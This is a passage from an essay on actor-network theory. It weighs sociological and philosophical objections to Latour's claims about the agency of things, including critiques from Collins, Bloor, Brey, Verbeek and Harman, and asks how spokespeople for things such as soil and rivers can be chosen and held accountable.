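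Pickering's alternative relies on the fact that while research is under way, nobody knows what the material will do. Scientists try something, run into a problem, adjust the equipment and try again, which he compares to tuning a radio without knowing what the signal sounds like. He takes an example from the physician Ludwik Fleck's history of the Wassermann test for syphilis. At first the test detected barely 15 to 20 percent of confirmed cases, but after many people had worked on the procedure, it detected 70 percent or more. Pickering argues that during those years the scientists were in no better position than a sociologist to say what the material could do. A sociologist can therefore record the adjustments as they happen, without using the scientists' later explanation.

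Latour later drew a similar distinction, between performance and competence, in *How Better to Register the Agency of Things*, a 2014 lecture. His example is cotton that soaks up water. He describes a performance when people at a laboratory bench watch the material absorb water without yet knowing its properties. Once everyone knows the substance as "hydrophilic cotton", absorbing water is one of its attributes, which Latour calls a competence. A textbook gives only the competence, so somebody who was there for the performance can report things that the textbook leaves out.

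This is the best answer to the dilemma, but it claims too much. Scientists and sociologists may be equally ignorant of how an experiment will end, but scientists are better at judging what has happened so far. A biologist who pulls up an empty bag can check whether the mesh is clogged, whether the adults have spawned and whether the plankton samples contain any larvae, while a sociologist in the same boat can see only that the bag is empty. Collins made the same discovery as Pickering on the road in Nevada, that the scientists did not know either, but he drew the opposite lesson. If even the physicists could not say what their detectors were doing, he saw no reason to think a sociologist could.

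Latour himself writes in *When Things Strike Back* (2000) that nothing is harder than finding a way to let objects object. He describes a laboratory experiment as a "rare, costly, local, artificial set up" that allows objects to bear on what scientists say about them. Collins and Yearley could have used this passage, because if studying a larva takes such a set-up, a person without one has to rely on someone who has it.

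### Bloor's "Anti-Latour"

David Bloor, a philosopher and sociologist at Edinburgh, criticised Latour on different grounds in his 1999 article "Anti-Latour". In the 1970s Bloor had formulated the strong programme, which holds that true and false beliefs need the same kind of causal explanation. Astronomers' belief that the earth goes round the sun has a history of training, instruments and institutions, just as astrologers' beliefs do. Before the strong programme, sociologists had usually explained errors by bias or ambition and assumed that true beliefs needed no explanation.

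Latour had often described the strong programme as using society to explain nature. Bloor replied that it explains people's beliefs about nature, not nature itself. He accepted that the material world acts on people's senses and helps to cause what they believe. He denied only that this influence is enough to explain why two people facing the same world believe different things.

Bloor's example is a dispute over the electron. In Chicago, Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny drops of oil and concluded that charge comes in units of a fixed size. In Vienna, Felix Ehrenhaft measured tiny particles of metal and reported charges smaller than Millikan's unit. If Millikan was right, electrons helped cause his belief in them, but they also acted on Ehrenhaft's instruments and so helped cause his disbelief. A factor common to both cases cannot explain the difference between them. Bloor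 wrote that in this sense the electron drops out of the story, and the sociologist should look at what differed between the two men.

Latour replied in the same issue with *For Bloor and Beyond*. He acknowledged his Paris group's debt to Bloor, but said it had been unable to keep that inheritance intact because of the strong programme's "impossible definition of the social world". On the electron, he objected that Bloor lets things into the story only if they make no difference to it. He joked that they are there only to prove that Bloor isn't an idealist, someone who thinks that only minds and ideas exist.

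*When Things Strike Back* presents Latour's objection to Bloor's idea of society as a paradox, in which a social explanation of science fails if it succeeds and discredits the rest of social science too. Latour thought that attempts to explain hard facts by social causes had plainly failed, which made him suspect that such explanations had never worked for religion or art either. Sociologists hadn't noticed because believers and artists had less power than physicists to object.

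Bloor is right that explaining a belief differs from explaining the thing it is about, and Latour often blurs the two. But Bloor's example is weaker than it looks, because Millikan and Ehrenhaft were observing different materials. Millikan's oil formed smooth round drops of known density. Physicists later suggested that Ehrenhaft's metal particles were less round or less dense than he assumed, which would have thrown off his calculations. If so, the particles helped cause the different results in Chicago and Vienna, and a historian who leaves them out will attribute the whole difference to the two men's training and temperament. This supports Latour's side, but the argument depends on physicists, because sociologists could not have discovered the problem with the particles' shape themselves.

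### Collins's later judgement

By 2018 Collins regarded the success of actor-network theory as a misfortune for his field. He told Fetz that Latour's "extraordinary dominance" still puzzled him. His only explanation was that Latour had made it possible to appear to study science without understanding any. This opened the field to people in the humanities who wanted to criticize science, and it grew enormously, but Collins thought it also became too loose. In his early study of the Salk Institute in California, Latour had observed the scientists as an anthropologist might observe a foreign people. "I don't think you learn much that way," Collins said.

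This is a rival's opinion, and a theory's popularity is poor evidence against it. The opinion also fits Callon badly, since he did interviews and read the biologists' papers closely. But his mistake about the later catches is the sort of error Collins has in mind.

Collins's own worries had also changed. In 1992 he and Yearley complained that Callon and Latour were handing authority back to scientists. In the interview he fears a world in which anybody can claim to be an expert and nobody can call tobacco-funded research unscientific when it reports that smoking is harmless. Since a 2002 paper with Robert Evans, he has argued that experience and expertise make some people's opinions worth more than others'. Collins describes this as a change of focus rather than a change of mind.

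The change matters a good deal for the parliament of things. The objection of 1992 is strongest against actor-network theory as a kind of sociology, because a sociologist who depends on biologists for the facts about larvae has little to add about larvae. The parliament doesn't need sociologists to have such knowledge, because scientists speak for things there. Collins and Yearley's argument supports this arrangement, since it implies that whoever speaks for a thing should have worked with it.

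### A test for accounts that include things

The dispute suggests that we can test any account in which a thing plays a part in events by checking whether the account contains information about the thing that the scientists' reports did not.

Callon's study mostly fails as an account of what the larvae did. Its information about them comes from the biologists, and where it departs from their publications it is less accurate. It does better at showing how far to trust the reports, because it describes how the researchers had to negotiate with their colleagues over what the count proved. An assembly member who is told that the species anchors would want to know about that negotiation.

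Callon could have met the sociologists' objection by asking around the harbour about the visitors who disturbed the lines. He might have learned why some bags held so few scallops. Such questions require no training in biology, and the biologists don't seem to have pursued them.

The objection is weaker against Latour's example of the door. An engineer's manual probably wouldn't mention the people whom the hydraulic closer shuts out, but Latour could see them, as could anyone who stood in the corridor for an hour. The claim that sociologists have no independent access to things is too strong in such cases.

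Collins's laser study passes this test too, although he would not have described it as an account of what lasers do. Every laboratory with a working laser had people who had spent time with someone else who had one. Laboratories without such contact built devices that looked right but did not work. The physicists' publications alone would not have shown that written instructions were not enough. Collins did not need to be a laser physicist to establish this, because he could see whether the target caught fire.

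How much an outsider can say therefore depends on the thing. Anyone can watch a door or a laser beam. With larvae, an outsider can count what is in the bag but needs a biologist to explain why it is empty, and with Weber's detectors even the specialists could not agree on what they were seeing. An investigator who reports to an assembly should mark which of these cases applies to each statement. Where only specialists can tell what happened, the investigator should name them and leave the testimony to them. If they disagree, the investigator should report both versions, having no independent knowledge to settle the matter.

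## Whether a thing can act or bear responsibility: the philosophers' objection

Witnesses can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about who or what did it. Latour's best-known example is a shooting. His chapter *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* in *Pandora's Hope* starts from two American slogans. Gun-control campaigners say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) answers that people kill people.

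Latour reads each slogan as a theory of what a tool contributes. On the campaigners' theory, carrying a gun changes a person and may turn a citizen who would otherwise just have been angry into a criminal. On the NRA's theory, the person was good or bad to begin with, and the gun only speeds up a killing that would have happened anyway. Latour admits he is caricaturing both.

In Latour's own version, an angry person wants revenge but may not be strong enough to take it, and so picks up a gun. If the person carries on with the original aim, the gun was just a tool, as the NRA holds. If the gun's function takes over, gun-control campaigners are right. More often, Latour thinks, a new aim appears that belonged to neither the person nor the gun, and someone who wanted only to injure now wants to kill. He calls this pair a "citizen-gun" and treats it as the actor. The gun has changed too, since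 a gun in a drawer is different from one pointed at someone who is screaming.

Latour concludes that action belongs to associations. For example, a chimpanzee and a sharpened stick together reach a banana. "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies," he writes, because flying requires airports and much else besides the aircraft. One participant may still be the prime mover, but identifying it does not explain how the others made the action possible.

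Two steps in the argument go further than the example supports. The gun has made killing easy, and may have suggested it, but the new aim exists only in the shooter's mind. Latour then writes that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants", without explaining why things that jointly cause a death should also share responsibility for it.

### Four meanings of "it acts"

Someone who says that a thing acted may be making any of four claims. These claims are easy to confuse with one another when the thing is a gun, so the table compares a gun with a two-year-old child.

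| Claim | What has to be true | Gun | Two-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes a causal difference | Without it, events would have gone differently | Yes | Yes |
| It pursues goals | It has aims of its own | No, only a function that people gave it | Yes |
| It is morally responsible | It can tell right from wrong and answer for what it did | No | No |
| It has interests that count | Events can be good or bad for it, and others should care | No | Yes |

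Actor-network theory defines an actor by the difference it makes, which commits the theory only to the causal claim. But Latour often writes as if more followed. In the gun chapter he says that non-human agents can have goals, and adds in brackets that engineers prefer to call them functions. The engineers have good reason to, because a function is what people made a thing for or use it for, while a goal is something the thing itself is trying to reach. A door-closer with a broken piston doesn't look for another way to shut the door.

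### How things make a difference

Even the claim that objects cause things can be hard to make precise. In *Artifacts as Social Agents*, the philosopher of technology Brey (2005) distinguishes three views of where an object's effects come from. Realists attribute them to its physical design, and social constructivists to the way groups of people interpret it. Actor-network theory takes what Brey calls a hybrid view, in which the effects come from the object's place in a network, and the analyst does not sort them into physical and social ones.

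Brey's examples include a bench in the hallways of Victorian houses, where servants and tradesmen had to wait. It was hard and plain, and above it hung an ornate mirror and carved hat hooks. The bench reminded those who sat on it of their low rank. Its hardness was physical, but the bench could mark rank only because Victorians thought plain things suitable for the lower classes.

Social constructivists can explain the bench, but they have more trouble with a device that kept a car's engine from starting until the driver and passengers had fastened their seat belts. American law once required this device in new cars. Drivers could not start the car by interpreting the device differently, although someone who understood the wiring could disconnect it.

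Brey credits the hybrid view with making it easy to notice that a porter and a door-closer do the same job, but he objects that it loses details people need when they want to change something. They can resist physical force by altering the device, but to resist the force of a symbol they may need to produce a different symbol. Brey therefore wants analysts to separate the physical and social contributions wherever they can. In the Spanish village of Ibieca, for example, running water and washing machines only made it possible to do laundry at home. The villagers abandoned the public fountain and washbasin because most of them preferred washing at home, and the ties between them weakened as a result.

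His political objection is more serious. Brey argues that analysts who describe people and things in exactly the same terms cannot single out people as responsible, oppressed or victimised without applying those words to things too. This would be a severe defect in an assembly that has to deal with injustice. But generalised symmetry is a rule for describing a dispute, and an investigator can add a second description in ordinary moral language. After using the shared vocabulary to help show how benches, manners and house plans kept servants in their place, the investigator can ask who humiliated whom. Brey's objection holds against anyone who stops after the first description, or who, like Latour with the gun, uses a moral word such as "responsibility" as though it were part of the shared vocabulary.

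### Why responsibility stays with people

Brey returned to the question nine years later in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014), which defines a moral agent as a being that can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, that others expect to behave morally, and that is accountable for what it does. He accepts Latour's observation that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule about driving slowly, and he agrees that philosophers had paid too little attention to such objects. But he thinks that calling a speed bump a moral agent hides two important differences.

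One difference is that people can ask a police officer why he stopped a car, and his answer will refer to what he believed and intended. A speed bump has no beliefs or intentions. It slows cars because engineers and traffic authorities wanted cars to slow down, so people have to ask them for the reasons. The other difference is that people can deliberate with the officer. They can present arguments, appeal to his conscience or complain about him, but they can only rebuild or remove a speed bump.

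Brey proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. For safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, a pothole that happens to slow traffic is an unintentional positive factor, and oil that someone pours on a road to cause crashes is an intentional negative factor. People can be moral factors too, but only people can also bear responsibility. Brey makes a partial exception for future robots that might deliberate about right and wrong, though he expected even these to lack some features of full moral agents.

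Waelbers and Dorstewitz (2014), in *Ethics in Actor Networks*, object that actor-network theory describes people in the same behaviourist vocabulary as things. This vocabulary describes conduct from the outside and so leaves out the intelligence, sympathy and reflection that go into a responsible choice. To fill this gap, they propose drawing on Charles Darwin's account of the virtues and the pragmatism of the American philosopher John Dewey. The political theorist Langdon Winner had made a related complaint in 1991, that social constructivists avoid taking moral positions. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, judged that most of Winner's criticisms also applied to actor-network theory.

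In the shooting example, Latour describes how a wish to injure turns into a wish to kill, but he doesn't say whether the person notices the change and could still put the gun down. A court would want to know this before deciding how much to blame the shooter.

### Verbeek's middle position

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek accepts much of Latour's account of the influence of things, but he does not put people and things on the same level. *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) reports that he criticises traditional ethics for treating artefacts as passive instruments whose moral relevance depends entirely on people. He uses the term "mediation" for the way technologies shape what people perceive and do.

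One of his examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan presents the foetus as a possible patient, and its existence gives parents a decision they didn't have before, since declining the scan is also a choice. In a simpler case, designers introduced revolving doors to keep out the wind, but the doors also kept out people in wheelchairs.

Verbeek's position became bolder over time. In 2005 he wrote that things have no intentions and cannot be responsible for what they do, although they "carry morality" by shaping people's experience. By 2008 he held that "moral agency is distributed over both humans and technological artefacts". *The Ethics of Supernumerary Robotic Limbs* also quotes him as giving technologies "an active, though not a final, role in morality".

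Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reject distributed moral agency. They reconstruct Verbeek's case for it as an argument with three premises and dispute each one.

- *Technologies actively shape people's lives.* A thermal camera shows where a house loses heat and hides the colour of the front door, but Peterson and Spahn say that the camera itself is passive. The active party is whoever decided to make or sell it.
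- *People and technologies no longer exist separately.* A solar-powered satellite could keep going for decades if humanity died out. If Verbeek means only that technologies affect what people believe, then the same is true of the Pope, who nevertheless exists separately from the people he influences.
- *Technologies have intentionality, or a direction of their own.* Verbeek points out that a fountain pen slows writers down and encourages them to think each sentence through. Peterson and Spahn answer that a path through an Alpine valley also steers the people who use it, and it would be a mistake to call the path an agent.

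Peterson and Spahn argue that artefacts are never moral agents and never morally responsible, but that they sometimes affect whether an action is right or wrong. They call this the Weak Neutrality Thesis. Suppose a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. They die if the suitcase holds an atomic bomb, but nobody is hurt if it is empty. The terrorist makes the same movement with the same intention in both cases, yet Peterson and Spahn think the bomb's presence can change the moral evaluation of the act.

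Peterson and Spahn's objection to intentionality and their refusal to hold artefacts responsible both succeed. They are less convincing when they name the designer as the active party. The designers of revolving doors did not set out to exclude anyone, so their intentions cannot explain why the doors excluded people, and Peterson and Spahn accept that an artefact's function may depart from what its designer had in mind. "Neutrality" is also an odd name for their view, since it allows that the presence of a bomb can make pressing a button wrong. Verbeek's 2005 position is close to theirs, since both hold that things shape conduct and that only people are answerable for it.

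Philosophers still dispute whether an artefact can have a moral character of its own. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, argues that it can, because artefacts make some actions more likely than others in given circumstances. On this account, an object's values can change over time and do not simply reflect what its designers wanted. Describing an object's influence is different from judging it, and *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* criticises both Latour and Verbeek for equating the two, when people also expect ethics to examine what technology is doing to them. For example, showing that ultrasound changes how parents see a pregnancy does not establish whether the change is good.

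### Does shared agency let people off?

Peterson and Spahn warn in a footnote that if artefacts enter into moral judgements, people may start to blame bombs and chemicals for atrocities and pay too little attention to those who used them. This is a practical worry, and they give no evidence that it happens. In a course text on this kind of approach, the online teaching platform FutureLearn says instead that showing the moral significance of things does not mean blaming cars for accidents, and that it helps people design and use technology more responsibly.

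A car accident is a good test. *An absurdist ethics of AI* (2025) compares two people who harm someone they failed to notice. A pedestrian who knocks somebody over may get nearly all the blame, while a driver who hits a person running across a highway may get much less. The car was moving fast and limited what the driver could see, and the person should have known to stay off the road.

The driver is less to blame here because of what he could see and reasonably expect, not because the car takes on some of the blame. If he had been speeding or looking at his phone, the car's presence would not excuse him. If the highway authority had known for years about a blind bend in the road, it would be partly responsible too.

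Blaming one person for an outcome also need not reduce anyone else's blame. If a dealer knowingly sells a gun to someone who has threatened a neighbour, the dealer is to blame for the sale, and the shooter is no less guilty of the shooting. Brey therefore thinks that mapping a network can strengthen accountability by showing who contributed to an outcome, including people whom an inquiry into the last person in the chain would miss. Latour suggests that one could also describe the gun as what the gun lobby puts into the hands of unsuspecting children, and this description identifies people who can be questioned.

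Accountability does weaken when an inquiry assigns part of the responsibility to a thing and stops there, because a thing cannot explain itself, apologise or pay compensation. An assembly can guard against this by asking, whenever a speaker says that a thing was partly to blame, who designed, installed or maintained it, or could have removed it. Sometimes the answer will be nobody. The fishermen of St Brieuc could have explained their Christmas Eve raid, and others could have judged their reasons, but the larvae had no reasons to give, so an assembly would record their failure to settle as a cause without blaming them.

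### Harman's objection: what lets a thing change?

The philosophers discussed so far accept that things have effects. Graham Harman, an American philosopher who greatly admires Latour, disputes in *Prince of Networks* (2009) Latour's view that an object is no more than what it modifies, transforms, perturbs or creates. He argues that such an object would have nothing left over with which to do something new.

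The argument goes back to Aristotle, who used it against the Megarians, a Greek school that held that a thing is only what it is at this moment. A man sitting on a couch must be able to stand up. But if he is nothing beyond his present relations, including his relation to the cushions, then sitting is part of what he is, and it is hard to see how the same man could stand. Harman also imagines giving up his job as a professor in Cairo to become a carpenter in Iowa. His years in Egypt would have changed him, but the carpenter would still be Harman, even though "Harman the Cairo professor" would no longer exist.

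His other argument concerns the present. If hundreds of new observers look at a house from angles nobody has tried before, they create new relations but not a new house. Even if every possible observer saw it from every possible angle, only the house would keep out the wind and rain, so Harman concludes that it is more than its relations.

According to *Prince of Networks*, Latour answers that things change by enlisting other things. The man stands up because nerves excite his muscles and a hard floor supports his weight. Harman agrees that saying an oak is "potentially" in an acorn explains nothing. He also agrees that the atomic bomb was not lying dormant in Robert Oppenheimer, who had to bring together uranium, metallurgists, security guards and government money. But he argues that things must exist and have qualities of their own before they can join a new alliance.

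Latour and Harman discussed this at the London School of Economics in February 2008. According to Foster's *Ontologies without Metaphysics* (2011), Latour did not deny that things may have qualities that never show, but he asked how anyone could know that something was there if it never showed itself. Harman thought this confused what exists with what people can know.

Harman also takes Latour's idea of "plasma" as an apparent admission that Latour needs some hidden reserve. Plasma is Latour's word for everything that no network has yet measured or connected. He says that if the networks were the London Underground, plasma would fill the rest of the city. Foster replies that Latour says only that plasma lacks a social form, so it may well have another kind of form.

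Latour's best reply would be to treat his definition as a rule about evidence. Under this rule, nobody may claim more for a thing than its trials have shown, and when it behaves unexpectedly, people should look first for something new in its surroundings. The biologists at St Brieuc did this when they attributed the erratic catches to the breeding stock and the climate rather than to an undiscovered trait in the larvae.

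This explains much of how things change, but it does not fully answer Harman. A larva that drifts into a mesh bag may attach itself by a thread, but a grain of sand does not, however favourable the conditions, so the larva must already differ from the sand before it meets the bag. Latour could say that the difference lies in how the larva's parts act on one another. Harman could accept that, since he agrees that objects depend on their components, but then the larva is more than what it does to other things. In a later restatement, quoted in *The Surplus of Objects* (Carrigan, 2017), Harman calls what Latour leaves out a "surplus of reality".

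Latour's politics also depends on this surplus. He uses "recalcitrance" to mean a thing's capacity to behave differently from how its spokesperson said it would. A thing with that capacity is more than the record of its past trials. Latour can concede this and keep his rule about evidence, because the rule limits only what a spokesperson may claim, and the thing may still do something new.

### What the parliament needs

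The parliament of things needs only the claim that a thing makes a causal difference to put it on the agenda. If chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, the assembly needs somebody who can report what they do, and it must keep in mind that they may behave differently later. The gases do not need to have goals. They do not need to be responsible either, because the people who speak for them, make them and use them can answer for their own conduct.

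A spokesperson needs to claim that a thing has interests only when asking the assembly to protect it for its own sake. At Latour's ozone meeting, one member reports on behalf of the ozone hole, but nobody would expect that member to argue that the hole should be allowed to grow. The hole has a representative because it affects everyone else at the meeting. A cholera bacterium might have a representative for the same reason.

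Causal importance therefore gives no reason to protect a thing for its own sake. Harman's surplus of reality doesn't either, because on his account a stone has one too. The spokesperson has to show that something can be good or bad for the thing itself, and that this should count. The argument is easiest for animals that can suffer, such as whales. It is harder for trees, which can be healthy or sick but probably feel nothing, and harder still for rivers, since people disagree about whether a river has a good of its own. An assembly may also decide to protect a river because a community depends on it or regards it as sacred, but then the assembly is acting at least partly for the community's sake.

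Spokespeople should therefore say which kind of case they are making. A hydrologist who reports that a dam will halve a river's flow needs good measurements. To claim that the dam would wrong the river, the hydrologist must also explain why the lower flow is bad for the river itself, apart from the harm to its fish and to the people downstream.

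## How to choose and test those who speak for things

A river cannot choose the hydrologist who argues against a dam, or object if the hydrologist gets it wrong, so an assembly has to judge such people by other means. In his 1994 outline, Latour looks for those means by comparing what scientists do for things with what politicians do for voters.

### Two kinds of representation

A political representative speaks and acts for people who have delegated that job, while a scientist represents a thing by describing it correctly. In Latour's view, the modern constitution keeps these two meanings of representation apart, so politicians decide without expert knowledge and the experts who have it cannot decide. Officials who deal with both can present a political choice as a technical finding, or the reverse.

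Latour had already compared the scientist with the sovereign, since both speak for others who are silent. In the outline he extends the comparison to how people settle doubts about a spokesperson. Opponents dispute whether that person represents the constituents faithfully and whether he or she has a mandate to speak at all. A series of tests settles the dispute for the time being, and an institution or a device then makes the result last.

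Suppose a union leader says the members will strike over a pay offer. The employer doubts it, the union holds a ballot, and the count settles who was right until the next offer. Similarly, if a company doubts a chemist who says its factory's waste is killing fish, a laboratory can test the claim by keeping fish in diluted waste. If regulators accept the result, they may install a permanent gauge in the river to do the chemist's job.

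Latour still distinguishes science from politics. Scientists need a chain of instruments and records that connects their statements to the thing they speak for. Politicians have to keep returning to their voters and revising what they say on their behalf. Officials need documents that follow from one another and carry the right signatures. Everyone in the assembly does some of each kind of work. A scientist, for example, also has to keep the support of colleagues and funders, but winning an election is not evidence that someone's claims about soil are correct.

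### Who speaks for the soil

Latour's main example comes from the Brazilian Amazon. In October 1991 he joined an expedition near Boa Vista to find out whether the forest was advancing on the savannah or the savannah on the forest. The botanist Edileusa Setta-Silva thought the forest was advancing. She had found savannah trees dying for lack of light up to ten metres inside it, but she knew the same evidence could support the opposite conclusion. The soil scientists Armand Chauvel and René Boulet expected the savannah to be advancing. The forest stood on clay and the savannah on sand, and as far as they knew, clay soils degrade into sandy ones but never the reverse.

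The team dug to test one simple explanation, that the border followed a difference in the ground underneath. Below fifty centimetres the soil was the same on both sides, so the answer had to lie in the upper layers. The team described these layers step by step, and a rival could have challenged any step.

| Step | What the team did | What a rival could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the holes | Measured angles with a compass and distances with a device that unwinds cotton thread | Would a line of holes elsewhere along the border show the same thing? |
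| Taking samples | Drilled to a set depth and wrote the hole and depth on each bag | Did anyone mix up the bags? |
| Judging colour | Held each clod behind a hole in a standard colour chart and noted the code | Would somebody else choose the same code? |
| Judging texture | Wetted the soil and kneaded it, since clay holds together and sand crumbles | Do laboratory measurements of grain size agree? |
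| Comparing samples | Set clods in rows of small cardboard boxes, by hole and depth | Are there gaps in the rows? |
| Drawing the result | Turned the rows into a diagram of the soil in cross-section | Does the diagram join up points that nobody sampled? |

The diagram looks nothing like a forest, but Latour thinks it is reliable because anyone who doubts it can trace it back to the notebook, then to a numbered clod, then to the hole. The judgement of texture was probably the least reliable step, because the soil scientists had no standard chart for it and relied on thirty years of practice. They discussed one sample until they agreed that it was somewhere between sandy clay and clayey sand.

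The team found a strip about twenty metres wide on the savannah side of the border, with more clay than the savannah and less than the forest. This suggested that the forest was somehow changing the soil before it spread, although a savannah breaking down old forest soil might leave the same strip. The team suspected that earthworms were producing the clay, and took some of the worms away in formaldehyde.

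A rival could have accepted all these measurements and still asked on whose behalf the team was speaking. Latour reports that the forest belonged to a landowner who wanted to know how to manage his savannah pasture. Orstom, a French research organisation, paid for the vehicle, the driver and the drill, and it could work there only with the consent of a Brazilian state that guarded its sovereignty closely. Latour regards such ties as a strength, but he goes too far when he writes that a science's degree of truth depends on its lack of autonomy. Allies pay for more holes and laboratory tests, but they can also influence where scientists dig and which question they ask. An assembly needs to ask about the soil and the funding separately, because good measurements don't show that the funder's question was the right one.

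### Seating the rivals

According to the expedition's report, the soil scientists would have concluded that the savannah was advancing if they had not had the botanical evidence. An assembly that invited only soil scientists would have heard a careful, well-documented case for that conclusion and had no reason to doubt it.

This is why Latour's distinction between the excluded, who have no seat, and a minority, which has only lost a vote, matters in practice. At Boa Vista, Setta-Silva's colleagues had to explain her trees because she was there, even though the trees did not prove her case.

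The distinction also affects how an assembly chooses its members. An organiser should look for people who hold different positions in the dispute, rather than one delegate from each scientific discipline, because the important disagreements occur within each discipline and each group of scientists has its own allies among politicians, officials and companies. Environmental groups do not automatically deserve to represent the forest. Latour claims, for instance, that an open-cast mine destroys less of the Amazon forest than extractivism, the gathering of forest products, although extractivism has the greener reputation.

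If the assembly seats rival spokespeople, a company can always hire someone to disagree. The assembly can reduce this risk by requiring rivals to have worked with the thing in question and to identify which step of the other side's evidence they dispute.

### Where a scientist's authority comes from

Latour borrows a formula from the Belgian philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who published *L'invention des sciences modernes* in 1993. In her account, experimenters gain the power to give things the power to authorize the experimenters to speak for them.

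The team at Boa Vista, for example, dug where the deep layers of soil could have turned out to be either different or the same. A difference would have explained the border. The layers were the same, so nobody could keep offering that explanation in the soil's name. The scientists had set up a test that could prove them wrong, and its result gave them the right to speak for the soil.

This is as close as a thing comes to choosing its spokesperson. But the scientists also decided what to ask and where to dig. Unlike a voter, who can raise a subject at a meeting that a politician would rather avoid, soil has an influence only on the questions that people ask about it or that its behaviour happens to force on them.

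### The objection from political theory

Political theorists have their own tests for a representative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation in a classic 1967 book. The formalistic view concerns the arrangements that create a representative. These are authorisation, which is how the representative obtained the position, and accountability, which is how constituents can punish or remove a representative who fails them.

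A river's delegate fails on both counts because the river can't appoint, instruct or dismiss anyone. Pitkin's other views help only partly. On the descriptive view, representatives should resemble those they represent, but a hydrologist is nothing like a river. On the symbolic view, a representative stands for something in people's minds, as a flag does, so representation depends on those people and not on the river. The substantive view asks whether the representative acts in the interest of the represented. A hydrologist might, but someone first has to establish what the river's interest is.

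*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* notes that people who speak for a human group without standing for election also lack authorisation beforehand and accountability afterwards. But members of the group, unlike things, can object in public that nobody asked them.

Brown's *Speaking for Nature* attributes the strictest conclusion to the political theorist Kerry Whiteside. Whiteside argues that because non-humans can't hold anyone to account, people should stop claiming to act for them, though they can still portray nature to one another, as a map or a report does. He would rather create deliberative bodies with enough authority to make legislatures revise environmentally harmful proposals. Brown answers that Whiteside does not explain what would make such bodies legitimate, or how their members would avoid making claims on behalf of others. The second objection is stronger,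 because a citizen who asks the legislature to withdraw a plan for a dam will soon have to say for whose sake.

Saward (2006), in *Representation*, treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and others may reject, and he divides every such claim into five parts. For example, an angling club might put forward its chairman to speak for a healthy trout stream.

- The maker, who advances the claim, is the club.
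- The subject, who stands for something else, is the chairman.
- The object is the club's idea of what it represents, in this case a healthy trout stream.
- The referent is the actual river, including everything in it that the club's idea leaves out.
- The audience, which accepts or rejects the claim, is the assembly.

The separation of object and referent is the most useful part of this scheme. In the early 1980s, during the dispute over a proposed dam on the Franklin River, a former Tasmanian premier called the river a "brown, leech-ridden ditch", while environmentalists described it as a wild river. These descriptions of the same river suggested different decisions.

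Saward thinks that several green political theorists overlook this step. Robert Goodin wants people to appreciate nature's objective values and take them into their own thinking, and John Dryzek wants people to listen to signals from the natural world. In Saward's view, both assume that representatives simply receive nature's interests, whereas he argues that delegates have to read interests into nature. He thinks the real river still limits what people can plausibly say about it, and he accepts a broad scientific consensus as a strong sign that a description is valid.

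Under this approach, a river's delegate can be legitimate if the audience accepts the delegate's claim to speak for the river. Democratic legitimacy is harder to obtain because, as Brown explains, in Saward's later work it depends on whether the represented accept the claim, which a river can't do.

Brown draws on Hobbes's idea of "representation by fiction", in which somebody else authorises a representative for a thing that cannot do so itself. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives the example of a bridge, whose overseer may act for its upkeep with authority from its owners or those who govern it. People can appoint a river's delegate in the same way, and other people can question and dismiss that delegate. Legal guardians for rivers work on a similar principle.

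This repairs authorisation and accountability, but it makes both depend on people with their own interests. The owner of a bridge presumably wants it to stand, but the people with authority over a river may want to dam it, which would put pressure on a delegate they can dismiss. It would be better if people with different interests in the river appointed the delegate jointly and none of them could remove the delegate alone.

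Brown also objects to how Latour often describes representation, as turning a multitude into a unit that speaks with one voice. Voters disagree with each other, so a politician who is faithful to some of them betrays others. The needs of a river's species can conflict too. A steady flow through the summer might suit one species of fish, while plants on the floodplain need the occasional flood. A single delegate for "the river" has to decide which of these matters more, and may not disclose that choice.

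### What recalcitrance can and cannot do

Latour's best answer on accountability is that things are recalcitrant. In *When Things Strike Back*, he writes that microbes, electrons and rock seams are indifferent to what scientists say about them, so an experiment can always turn out badly for the scientist. But human subjects faced with scientific authority tend to behave as they think the researcher expects, and the researcher mistakes this for a solid result.

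Someone who speaks for a river has a harder time making up for a failure than someone who speaks for voters. A politician who has broken a promise may win voters back with a tax cut, but a hydrologist who predicted that a reservoir would fill in three years has no similar remedy if it is still half empty in the fourth.

However, the refutation can come late, and the wrong people may suffer from it. Only ruined land refuted the soil scientist of the 1950s who promised lasting pasture in the Amazon. Latour later suggested (Antolínez, 2023, *Friends or Foes of Nonhumans?*) that things disrupt political life when scientists translate them badly, much as citizens overthrow a government that does not represent them. The comparison is misleading because citizens who overthrow a government remove the people who failed them, whereas a flood hits whoever lives on low ground and may spare the official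 who ignored the forecast. Recalcitrance shows that a spokesperson was wrong, but people still have to notice the error and replace the spokesperson.

The more serious limit is that we can test a spokesperson's predictions about a thing, but not their claims about what it prefers. Measurements can show whether a dam has halved a river's flow, but if a hydrologist says the river was better off before, a rival could claim that it is just as well off now that it is a lake. Even if the dam burst, one delegate might call it the river's protest while an engineer blamed the concrete.

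Animals are a partial exception, because experiments can test what they want, which is not possible with a river. Researchers can offer hens a choice between two kinds of floor, or see how heavy a door the hens will push open to reach a nest. The results are evidence of what hens want, though only among the options the researchers thought of.

Some writers hope that people can represent a thing better by forming a closer relationship with it. Melbourne Law School's *How do we speak for nature?* distinguishes speaking "about" a river, speaking "for" it as a trustee or guardian, and speaking "with" it, which requires enough intimacy for the river to express its own agency. Someone who has lived beside a river for decades may well notice changes that a gauge misses, and deserves a hearing for that reason. But two people who know the river equally well can still disagree about what is good for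 it, and they can't ask the river who is right.

Lash reads Latour as giving objects the ability to judge. In Lash's account, an object judges when it turns something into another form and passes it on, as a river gauge does when it converts the height of the water into a number. This kind of judgment doesn't let objects assess the delegates who speak for them.

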